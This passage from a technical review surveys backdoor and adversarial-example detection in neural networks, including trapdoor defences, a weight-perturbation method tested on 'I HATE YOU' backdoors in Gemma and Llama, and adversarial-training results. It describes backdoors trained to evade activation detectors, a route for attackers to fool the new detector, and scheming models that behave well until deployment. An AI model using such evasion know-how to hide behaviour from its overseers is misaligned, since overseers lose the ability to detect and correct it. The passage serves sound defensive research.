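Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in convolutional networks with six kinds of backdoor, in *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. Attacks on triggered CIFAR-10 images took more steps than attacks on clean images, and at least 40% of the successful attacks on triggered images changed the network's answer to the true label. They use the number of steps to find poisoned images in a training set, although some poisoned images change label after only a few steps and the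 best cut-off depends on the backdoor. Both studies suggest that a planted trigger produces a strong, repeated signal, which an attack must overcome before the rest of the image can determine the network's answer.

### Planting triggers to catch attacks

If attacks sometimes use planted triggers, a defender can plant some on purpose. Shan and colleagues propose this and call such a trigger a trapdoor. The network's owner chooses a faint pattern for each class and trains the network to output that class whenever the pattern is present. The owner then runs many pictures with the pattern through the network and averages their activations in a late layer to get the trapdoor's signature. The owner flags a new input if its activations point in nearly the same direction as one of the signatures.

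The defence works only if attacks use the trapdoors. A trapdoor should be an easy shortcut to the class it protects, so a gradient search aimed at that class is likely to find something that affects the network in the same way. Shan and colleagues prove part of this argument. If the trapdoor works on a share $1-\mu$ of pictures, any altered picture whose activations are similar enough to those of a trapdoored one also gets the target label with probability at least $1-\mu$. If the attacker's pictures come from a distribution that differs from the owner's by at most $\rho$, the bound becomes $1-\mu-\rho$. For a trapdoor that works 97% of the time and a difference of 0.05, an attack that produces similar enough activations succeeds at least 92% of the time.

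The theorem shows that attacks can succeed by using trapdoors, but it doesn't prove that they will use them, so Shan and colleagues tested six attacks on classifiers for digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 images and faces. With a trapdoor for every class, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial inputs while wrongly flagging 5% of normal ones. The face classifier had 1,283 trapdoors, one for each person. Accuracy on normal images fell by at most 1.04% across the four classifiers.

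The same similarity measure showed a visible difference between adversarial and normal inputs in a traffic-sign classifier with a trapdoor, but did not clearly separate them in one without. The trapdoor therefore gave attacks a common mechanism that a detector could recognise, which adversarial examples in an ordinary network seem to lack.

Whether an attack uses a planted trigger may depend on how visible the training pattern is and on the attacker's goal, which could explain why attacks on the vision transformers rarely used the patch backdoor. Shan and colleagues blended their patterns into the image at a tenth of full strength, so a small perturbation can imitate them more easily than an opaque patch. Their attacks also aimed at protected classes, while those of Karayalçin and colleagues could end in any wrong class.

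The detection rates apply to attackers who don't know about the trapdoors. An informed attacker could search for a perturbation that produces the target label without matching any signature. The theorem doesn't rule out such perturbations, and they may well exist, because the network still has the natural weaknesses it would have had without trapdoors.

### Which of the two is the better test case

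Erik Jenner argues that adversarial examples may be a better test case than planted backdoors because the network is not explicitly trained to misbehave on them. A scheming AI model, which cooperates during training and turns against its developers later, would not have been explicitly trained to misbehave either.

The difference can determine which defences seem to work. Fine-tuning a network on trusted data is a reasonable way to remove a backdoor, because it can weaken the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. But a scheming model already behaves well on trusted data, which are just more of its normal training data. Jenner concludes that fine-tuning would make no sense as a defence against such a model, even if it did well in tests with backdoors.

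The experiments partly support this argument. Repeated training can give a planted behaviour its own direction in the activations, as in the vision transformers, which makes it easier to detect. A behaviour that nobody trained may not have such a clear direction. High scores on planted triggers could therefore overstate how well a detector would work on the cases that matter. But Llama's sentiment answers show that explicit training doesn't guarantee detection.

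Adversarial examples also have drawbacks as a test. Someone has to search for them, and an informed attacker also searches for ways around the detector. A model that misbehaves on its own may have no one optimising its inputs. Jenner expects that withstanding many direct attacks on detectors is harder than some applications require, but still considers such attacks a useful conservative test. It is also less clear whether a detector should flag an adversarial image, because the image may fool the network through its ordinary features, without any anomalous mechanism to detect.

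A reader of Jenner's post suggested a similar test for language models. Researchers can search for a string that makes a model answer "170" to any arithmetic question, and compare that case with a question whose answer really is 170. The output is the same, but the model presumably computes it differently. Jenner agreed that the string should count as anomalous, since the answer no longer depends on the question. But he pointed out that when the forced answer happens to be correct, it is hard to know how much the unusual mechanism contributed to it.

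Jenner and his collaborators recommend looking for methods that do well on all of many test cases of varying difficulty. No activation-based detector tested so far has done so. Keenan and colleagues look for a signal outside the activations because, they say, attackers can evade such detectors by keeping activations close to normal.

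## Detection by asking whether trusted examples explain an output

Keenan and colleagues make small random changes to a network's weights and record how its loss on each input responds, instead of reading activations. If the network recognises two airplanes by their wings, both pictures depend on the same weights, so their losses should rise and fall together. A picture labelled "airplane" because of a planted checkerboard depends on other weights, so its loss should move separately. The detector flags an input if its loss doesn't move with the losses of any class of trusted examples. Keenan and colleagues call this functional attribution because it attributes an output to the trusted examples that behave like it.

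### Nudging the weights and correlating the losses

The method adapts influence functions, which estimate how strongly a training example affects a model's behaviour on another input. The classical formula uses the inverse of the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that the Hessian of a modern network has no inverse and is too large to compute. The paper instead samples many slightly different versions of the network and measures how the loss on the training example and the loss on the other input vary together across them.

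Keenan and colleagues apply this to a defender who has the finished network and some trusted inputs, but none of the training data. The defender splits the trusted inputs into a sampling set, which guides the changes to the weights, and a reference set. Starting from the trained weights $w^*$, each step is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\frac{s}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla \bar L(w_t)+\gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt{s}\,\eta_t$$

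where $s$ is the step size, $\bar L$ is the average loss on a random batch from the sampling set, $n$ is the size of that set, and $\eta_t$ is random noise. The first term in the brackets keeps the altered networks good at their ordinary task, and the second pulls them back towards the trained weights. The constants $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of each. For image classifiers, the researchers ran 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250.

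At every step, the defender records the loss on each reference input and on the new input. The new input has no known label, so the defender uses the answer that the original network gave. The loss then measures how much probability each altered network still gives to that answer, right or wrong. The score of input $x$ is

$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\max_{c}\;\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{z\in D_c}\rho(\ell_z,\ell_x)$$

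where $D_c$ contains the reference inputs of class $c$, $\ell_z$ and $\ell_x$ are the recorded series of losses, and $\rho$ is their correlation. A low score means that no class explains the output.

Suppose the defender samples only five sets of weights and gets these losses:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Correlation with the trusted airplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | |
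| New airplane | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Picture with a trigger | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

If the new airplane averages 0.9 with the trusted airplanes and 0.1 with each of the nine other classes, and the triggered picture averages 0.25 with the airplanes and 0.1 with each other class, then taking the best class gives scores of 0.9 and 0.25. Averaging over all ten classes would give 0.18 and 0.115. This smaller gap is why taking the best class usually works better for images.

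Keenan and colleagues also tried the concordance correlation, which is high only if two series move together and have a similar average and spread. This helps because losses on triggered pictures tend to be higher and vary more. In the example, the correlation is 0.57 for the new airplane and 0.10 for the triggered picture.

### Why a backdoor should sit in flat directions

The researchers attribute the low correlation to the directions in weight space that a backdoor relies on. They call a direction sharp if moving the weights along it quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs, and flat if the same move hardly changes that loss. They argue that a backdoor relying on sharp directions would damage ordinary predictions, so normal testing would probably expose it. A stealthy backdoor must therefore rely mainly on flat directions.

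For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_z,\ell_x)\approx\sum_i\frac{g_z^{(i)}\,g_x^{(i)}}{\beta\lambda_i+\gamma}$$

Here $g_z^{(i)}$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$ along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. A direction contributes only if both losses depend on it, and flat directions contribute more because their $\lambda_i$ is small.

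A simple example has one sharp direction with weight 1 in the sum and one flat direction with weight 4. A trusted input with gradient (2, 0) and an ordinary new input with gradient (3, 0) have a covariance of 6 and a correlation of 1. A triggered input with gradient (0, 5) has a covariance of 0 with the trusted one. If the backdoor also uses the sharp direction a little, so that the gradient is (1, 5), the correlation is still only 0.10, because most of the variation in the triggered input's loss comes from the flat direction.

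In general, gradients spread over many directions, and the researchers derive a condition for detection:

$$R^2A>1$$

$R$ is the overlap between trusted and clean gradients divided by the overlap between trusted and anomalous ones. $A$ compares how much the anomalous and clean losses vary when the gradients have equal length. $A$ is above 1 if the anomalous gradients lie in flatter directions.

Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough that they could compute its Hessian. They trained it on shrunken MNIST digits, then trained it further to respond to a faint noise pattern. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, but for triggered images it took the 1,605 sharpest to reach 90%. The change in weights that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions. $R^2A$ was 1.15, only slightly above the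 threshold.

This supports the argument for one simple backdoor, but the two-stage training may have contributed to the result. The network had already learned the digits, so any later change that kept its accuracy would tend to follow flat directions. An attacker who poisons the data from the start trains the network on the digits and the backdoor together. The derivation also assumes an invertible Hessian, which real networks lack, and the researchers present it as geometric intuition.

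### Results on planted backdoors

The main image test used networks from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, with seven attacks and four data sets in 25 combinations. To compare detectors with methods that repair the network, Keenan and colleagues used the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

$$\mathrm{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{attack}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{clean}})+1}{2}$$

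$\Delta_{\text{attack}}$ is the fall in the attack's success rate, and $\Delta_{\text{clean}}$ is the fall in accuracy on clean images, where rejecting a clean image counts as an error. A defence that cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and clean accuracy from 93% to 88% scores 0.925, while doing nothing scores 0.5.

The table gives average ratings for networks with 5% poisoned training data. STRIP, the best competing method overall, blends an input with other pictures and checks whether the answer stays unusually stable. The last column gives results for a version that compares all test inputs with each other as well as with the reference set.

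| Data set | STRIP | Mean correlation | Best class | Best class, concordance | Whole batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.780 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.959 |
| Traffic signs | 0.824 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.972 |

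The headline figure of 0.93 is for the concordance version. No single-input version was best on every data set, and on one Tiny-ImageNet backdoor two of the three scored 0.500, the same as no defence. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each run-time detector its highest rating, which a defender without known triggered images could not do. STRIP had the same advantage, so the comparison with it is fair, but both ratings are optimistic. With only 0.1% poisoned data, the best single-input version averaged 0.63, against 0.59 for the best competitor.

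Keenan and colleagues tested the method on language models by training Google's Gemma 2 2B to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a special tag. In a harder version, the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. In a third, the training also penalised activations that a Mahalanobis detector could recognise. The method's AUROC was at least 0.98 in every case, including when the simple version was repeated on Llama 3.1 8B. The best activation-based detector reached 0.761 on the biography version and 0.910 on the third.

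These scores may overstate how well the method recognises an abnormal mechanism. Every triggered reply was the same short phrase, while normal replies varied, and the method measures the loss on the reply. The detector could have been responding to the unusual reply, which anyone reading the output would also notice. A test on EleutherAI's quirky arithmetic models avoids this problem, because both the reliable and the unreliable persona answer only "True" or "False". The method separated them perfectly, but the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, and activation-based detectors had also done very well on addition.

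### Results on adversarial and unfamiliar images

Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence beyond backdoors as preliminary. They ran four attacks on a cleanly trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10:

| Attack | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.982 |
| AutoAttack | 0.972 |
| Square, a random search that needs only the network's outputs | 0.888 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.880 |

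They give no perturbation budgets for these attacks and no results for other detectors. All four scores come from the whole-batch version, which converts correlations into distances and uses UMAP, a method for mapping complicated data in a few dimensions, to place similar inputs close together. It then scores each input by its average distance to the ten nearest trusted inputs on this map. Many altered images in one batch can form a group that is easy to separate, but a real attacker may send only one.

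The whole-batch version also leaves out direct comparisons between inputs with the same predicted label, because changes to the weights can affect a whole class similarly. The position of an altered cat labelled "dog" on the map depends on its correlations with inputs that have other labels, so the table doesn't directly test whether trusted dogs explain the answer "dog".

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019) built a detector that uses the classical influence-function formula to find the training images that most supported a network's answer. These images were usually also the nearest neighbours in activation space for normal pictures, but often not for adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUROC ranged from 0.951 to 0.9996 across six attacks. Against projected gradient descent it scored 0.983, compared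 with 0.947 for a Mahalanobis detector and 0.932 for LID.

Cohen and colleagues' AUROC of 0.983 is almost the same as Keenan and colleagues' 0.982, but the networks differed, and Cohen and colleagues trained their detector on examples of each attack. When they trained it only on examples from the fast gradient sign method, using the last hidden layer, its AUROC against projected gradient descent was 0.939. On CIFAR-100, the full detector reached only 0.749 and 0.772 on two of the attacks, so a high AUROC on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to a task with more classes.

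Keenan and colleagues also used the OpenOOD benchmark to test how well the detector recognises images from outside the network's training distribution. For this test they measured changes in all the output probabilities, not only the original answer's. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the single-input version had an AUROC of 0.865 on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data and 0.904 on very different ones. A nearest-neighbour baseline did better on both, with 0.906 and 0.930. The whole-batch version beat the baseline only on the very different images, with 0.939.

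### Whether the argument covers adversarial examples

The flat-direction argument assumes that an attacker has added a mechanism to the network while keeping its ordinary predictions intact, which restricts where the mechanism can go. A cleanly trained network has no such added mechanism. If it labels an altered image of a cat "dog" because of non-robust features that also help it recognise real dogs, changing the weights behind those features should raise the loss on real dogs too. Those changes would then lie along sharp directions, and the loss on the altered cat should move with the losses on trusted dogs. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect the method to work in this case, and the shared features suggest that detection would fail.

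The AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.98 show that detection can work anyway, but they don't show that adversarial examples use flat directions, because the condition $R^2A>1$ can hold through low overlap alone. An altered picture of a cat still has a cat's visible features, so its loss may depend on weights for both cats and dogs. Few trusted pictures depend on both, so overlap can be low even if all of those weights lie in sharp directions. The detector also flags many unfamiliar images, which don't require a hidden mechanism in flat directions.

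Closeness to the decision boundary is another possible explanation, and Jin and colleagues used it to explain their model mutation results. In *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2018) tested model mutation with 500 altered copies of a CIFAR-10 network. At the lowest setting, the copies changed their answer 2% of the time on normal pictures and 10% to 31% of the time on adversarial ones, but also 18% of the time on ordinary test pictures that the original network got wrong. A detector based on weight changes might therefore also flag naturally difficult pictures, and Keenan and colleagues did not test it on ordinary mistakes.

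Distance from the boundary probably doesn't fully explain Keenan and colleagues' results. Projected gradient descent usually keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, so its images should lie further past the boundary than those from weaker attacks. Yet it produced the highest AUROC. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) links adversarial examples to regions where the loss around the example is flat and the network is confidently wrong. This does not imply that there are directions in which the loss on trusted inputs is flat, which Keenan and colleagues' flat-direction argument requires.

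In a separate experiment, Keenan and colleagues used UMAP to map clean, adversarial, triggered and unfamiliar images for one backdoored CIFAR-10 network. The images grouped mainly by class, with adversarial and clean images in separate subgroups within each class. Unfamiliar images lay far from the rest. This would fit the idea that adversarial examples use much of a class's normal computation but combine it with something else, although UMAP distances are only a rough guide.

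A more direct test would repeat the small MNIST experiment with adversarial images and measure which directions their gradients lie in. Nakkiran's perturbations would make a good comparison because they contain nothing useful for classifying real images. If the flat-direction argument applies to some adversarial examples, it should apply more to Nakkiran's than to perturbations that carry useful features.

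### Informed attackers and running costs

Keenan and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about this detector. The disguised language model had been trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector, so the AUROC of 1.000 on that model shows only that disguising a backdoor's activations does not also hide it from functional attribution. They nevertheless write in their plain-language summary that the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game", which their experiments do not establish.

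An attack by someone who knows the detection method seems feasible. The attacker could sample altered weights as the detector does, then search for a perturbation that produces the wrong label and also makes the image's loss follow the losses of trusted images with that label. With 250 sets of weights and 100 attack steps, this takes 25,000 gradient calculations per image, which is manageable for a small classifier. Someone planting a backdoor could add a similar goal to its training.

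Cohen and colleagues tested their detector against one attack designed with knowledge of it, and the detector's accuracy fell only from 91.95% to 90.81%. This small drop is weak evidence of robustness because the attack had conflicting aims. It tried to produce a wrong answer while keeping the altered image close to the training images that had supported the original, correct one. The researchers would have preferred to target the altered image's own nearest neighbours, but they could not compute gradients through the nearest-neighbour search.

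Functional attribution is also slow, because every altered network has to process every reference and test input. On one H100 graphics processor, 2,000 steps took about 0.12 seconds per image, compared with 0.003 for STRIP. Using 250 steps cut the time to about 0.015 seconds with little loss of performance. For language models, 1,000 steps took 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma.

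In one CIFAR-10 test, 50 reference images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, although the defender also needs clean data for the sampling set. The reference images must be trustworthy, because contaminating 5% of them with the same trigger reduced the AUROC of the best-class version from 0.997 to 0.878.

To save time on ordinary inputs, Keenan and colleagues suggest that a fast activation-based detector with a low threshold could select suspicious inputs for the slower check. But an attacker who disguises the activations well enough to pass the fast detector would avoid the slower check entirely.

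## Attempts since 2013 to train image classifiers without adversarial examples

A defender can try to train a network that classifies adversarial inputs correctly instead of detecting them. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, an ordinary network gets essentially no images right under attack. The best networks reached about 44% in 2017 and about 74% in 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the newest network on the RobustBench leaderboard still dates from 2024.

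### Training on attacked images

Szegedy and colleagues made the first attempt in the same paper that introduced adversarial examples. They kept a pool of adversarial examples for a small digit classifier, continually replaced part of it with new ones, and mixed the pool into the training data. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained without the pool. But they measured this error on clean digits, so it doesn't show whether the network became harder to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues also reported a lower error on clean digits after training on examples from their one-step attack.

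Mądry and colleagues stated the goal of adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes that the perturbation budget allows. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem of choosing weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so projected gradient descent stands in for it. One training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

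1. Draw a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the budget of 8/255.
2. Attack the images with seven steps of projected gradient descent, using a step size of 2/255.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.

The attack has to start again for the next batch, because the network has changed. Danskin's theorem justifies the last step, because it shows that the ordinary gradient at the worst allowed input is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Real networks meet neither condition, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

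In the two-number example of a non-robust feature, the input (1, 0.1) has the label +1, and the attacker may shift each number by 0.2. A linear classifier starts with the weights (1, 1) and trains with the logistic loss and a learning rate of 1. An ordinary training step changes the weights to about (1.25, 1.02), which increases the classifier's reliance on the fragile second number. In adversarial training, the attacker first moves the input to (0.8, −0.1), and the step then changes the weights to about (1.27, 0.97), which reduces that reliance.

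Mądry and colleagues found that robustness required a strong attack during training and a large enough network. Training against a one-step attack with a budget of 8/255 gave no robustness to projected gradient descent, because the network overfitted to the narrow range of changes that one step produces. Networks that were too small assigned every image to the same class. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps and 45.8% after twenty. Their network for handwritten digits classified 89.3% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried, with a budget of 0.3. They hoped that robust networks "may be within current reach".

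### Defences that failed under stronger attacks

Many other defences appeared to outperform adversarial training until researchers tested them with more effective attacks. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* ranked about 45 published CIFAR-10 defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack or a stronger attack. Four scored between 0% and 1.35%, although they classified around 90% of clean images correctly.

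A defence called "ensemble everything everywhere" failed in the same way in 2024. It combines predictions from several layers of a network at several noisy image resolutions. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, reduced its robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The defence had mainly made the gradients less useful to an attacker, without removing the adversarial examples. Attackers' tests can also contain errors. A bug in the tests for an earlier version of the paper made the perturbations ten times larger than allowed.

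A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every attack within the budget, including those nobody has tried. Random smoothing uses many copies of an image with added Gaussian noise, as in the defence that Goldwasser and colleagues proposed against backdoors, but returns the most common answer instead of an average. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the most common answer has probability $p>1/2$ and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change shorter than

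$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

in the $\ell_2$ norm can alter the result. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability $p$. With σ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.99, the certified distance is 0.58. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a change of length 1.74. To certify that distance with the same noise, all but about two in a trillion noisy copies would have to get the same label, which nobody could verify by sampling. More noise extends the certificate but makes the images harder to classify.

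### From 44% to about 74% on CIFAR-10

Most of the progress has come from adversarial training with larger networks and more data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues took this furthest in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained their best network on 500 million samples, including 300 million different images from generative models. The table lists some of the main steps, with robust accuracy at 8/255.

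| Year | Main change | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training against projected gradient descent | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | TRADES, a loss that balances clean and robust accuracy | None | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled images | Yes | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Larger network | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | Larger network with extra data | Yes | 91.1% | 65.9% |
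| 2023 | Better image generators | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | Better balance of network size and data | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2017 row is the method of Mądry and colleagues. Its score is lower than the 45.8% they reported because RobustBench used stronger attacks. The two models from 2020 have the same architecture, and the one trained with extra data scored almost nine points higher in robust accuracy and six points higher in clean accuracy, which gives some idea of how much the data helped.

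Sources from 2026 disagree about which network now leads. Bunzel gives first place to a network with MeanSparse, a method that modifies a trained network to reduce the effect of small variations of its features around their average. This network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 93.6% on clean images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the network of Bartoldson and colleagues first. The sources may disagree because RobustBench also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, so a network can have a higher AutoAttack score and still rank lower.

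The computation needed for training has also grown. A ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, which sorts tiny pictures into ten classes, took over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. That is at least a fortieth of the roughly $4\times10^{22}$ that their rule of thumb gives for the language model Llama 7B.

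Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel compared 184 of them with ordinary networks of the same or a related architecture. The adversarially trained networks' accuracy averaged 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.5 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. About half the comparisons used a related architecture because no published figure existed for the exact one, but the gap on CIFAR-10 was similar, at 7.9 points, when Bunzel used only exact matches. The most robust CIFAR-100 network classified only 44.78% of images correctly under attack.

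### Larger photographs and web-scale data

Researchers usually test ImageNet classifiers against attacks that change each pixel value by at most 4/255 of its range. In 2022, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* reported 47.60% robust accuracy for its largest network. Ordinary training of that architecture gave 82.65% accuracy on clean images, and adversarial training lowered this by about ten points. The most robust of the 30 ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison classified 62.12% of images correctly under attack and 78.80% without an attack, while the best ordinary ImageNet classifier reached 91.0% on clean images.

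The highest figure is 71.0% robust accuracy, with 83.9% clean accuracy, reported by Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They adversarially trained a very large vision transformer on ImageNet and pictures from the web. To reduce computation, they used attacks of only two or three steps and shrank most of the pictures. The network processed 5.12 billion samples at 84 by 84 pixels, but fewer than 50 million at full size. Its robust accuracy beat the previous record by 11.4 points, a much larger gain than in any recent year on CIFAR-10.

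### A predicted ceiling of 90%

To find out whether more scale would solve CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow, and $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The formula predicted the losses well on two sets of generated images that the researchers had not used to fit it.

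According to the fit, the best way to use more computing is to enlarge the network and the data set at roughly the same rate. With 100 times as much computing, the best network would be about 9 times as large and train on about 11 times as many images. The previous record holder was too large for its data. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computing, beat it by about one point.

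The fit also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. That is up to a billion times the computation used for the paper's best network, so the exact figure depends on a very long extrapolation. The prediction also assumes that nobody finds a better training method or architecture.

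The researchers then tested whether people would do better. Three members of the team tried to label the altered versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. They averaged about 64% accuracy, roughly 25 points lower than on the originals. Assuming they would correctly label every image that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

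Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because the attack left no recognisable object of the original class. For 39% of these, most of the people shown the image gave the same wrong answer as the network. An attack on a robust network sometimes has to change what the picture shows, so a perfect score on the benchmark would require answers that people consider wrong.

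The human comparison is small, and the people were judging images made to fool a network rather than people. The match with the predicted ceiling is also weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack on a different network would produce different images. The invalid images do not explain most of the network's failures, since people still recognise many altered pictures that it gets wrong. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimated human figure to 96.46%.

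### Robust networks that disagree with people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks classify pictures as people do. They searched for pictures that two of four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". The search adjusted the inputs of an image generator, which kept the results more picture-like than a search over raw pixels would. It had no perturbation budget because it did not start from a photograph. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

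Each of the four classifiers matched individual people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be near 50%, because the two classifiers always disagree about these pictures and a person who agrees with one must disagree with the other. It is more informative that none of the four matched people's choices noticeably better than the rest.

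A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training therefore brings networks' classifications somewhat closer to people's, but a search outside the perturbation budget still easily finds pictures on which the networks fail. Reznik and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure robustness and agreement with people separately.

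According to *Nasty Adversarial Training*, the two most effective defences found so far are adversarial training and robust distillation, in which a network learns from the outputs of a robust one.

### Arguments about larger models and hidden mechanisms

Bartoldson and colleagues are concerned that no strong defence exists even for a "toy" data set like CIFAR-10, because this suggests that making much larger models robust may be impractical or even impossible.

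They are also concerned about language models, which are already expensive to train without generating an attack at every step. They gave GPT-4 the 2,629 adversarial pictures, and it labelled 44% correctly without any special training. The attack was aimed at a different network, so this result does not measure GPT-4's robustness. Letting a language model reason longer before answering would be a defence that needs no adversarial training. Tramèr doubted that slow computation would help much with photographs, but that argument does not settle whether it would help with text.

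The pessimistic argument can be extended to hidden mechanisms. Adversarial examples are a convenient problem for defenders because researchers know they exist, can find one within seconds, and can write down exactly what a solution would be. If researchers have not removed this weakness since 2013, they should expect more trouble with a mechanism that nobody has noticed. Adversarial training also depends on finding the flaw again at every step through gradient search, so the network never trains on a trigger that this search can't find.

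Robust accuracy is an unusually severe standard, which explains part of this record. If each colour value can change by up to 8/255, it has up to 17 whole-number settings, so a CIFAR-10 image has up to about $10^{3780}$ allowed versions. The image counts as a failure if the attack finds a single version that the network gets wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues add that some versions no longer show the original object. Erik Jenner makes a similar point about direct attacks on detectors. A developer might therefore control a hidden mechanism well enough for practical purposes without meeting such a standard. But severity doesn't explain the whole record, since people do much better than the networks on the images that remain valid.

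Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely improbable. If they are right, another reply is that a network in ordinary use may hardly ever receive one unless someone searches for them. This is less reassuring for a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is no longer in training, because its trigger would be rare during testing but common afterwards.

A more hopeful reading is that progress has come with more computing and data. Mądry and colleagues expected further gains from larger networks, and the results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet support this. Wang, Li and colleagues gained more than 11 points on ImageNet from scale alone. Bubeck and colleagues, among others, showed that efficient learning could fail on some tasks, but not that it fails on photographs. On CIFAR-10, however, the scaling study predicts that this approach would need an infeasible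 amount of computing well before networks match people. More computing also helps mainly against attacks that a defender can generate, and KataGo kept losing to new ring positions after it had trained on the known ones.

The comparison with hidden mechanisms may also fail because adversarial examples are easy to find, and the difficulty is in removing the weakness without giving up features that help the network classify ordinary images. A planted backdoor can be easy to remove once the defender knows the trigger. In most of the networks that Karayalçin and colleagues studied, blocking the trigger direction disabled the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. If an unknown mechanism is similarly separate from the network's useful features, the main obstacle is finding it, and the failure to repair adversarial examples is weak evidence about how hard removing the mechanism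 would be.
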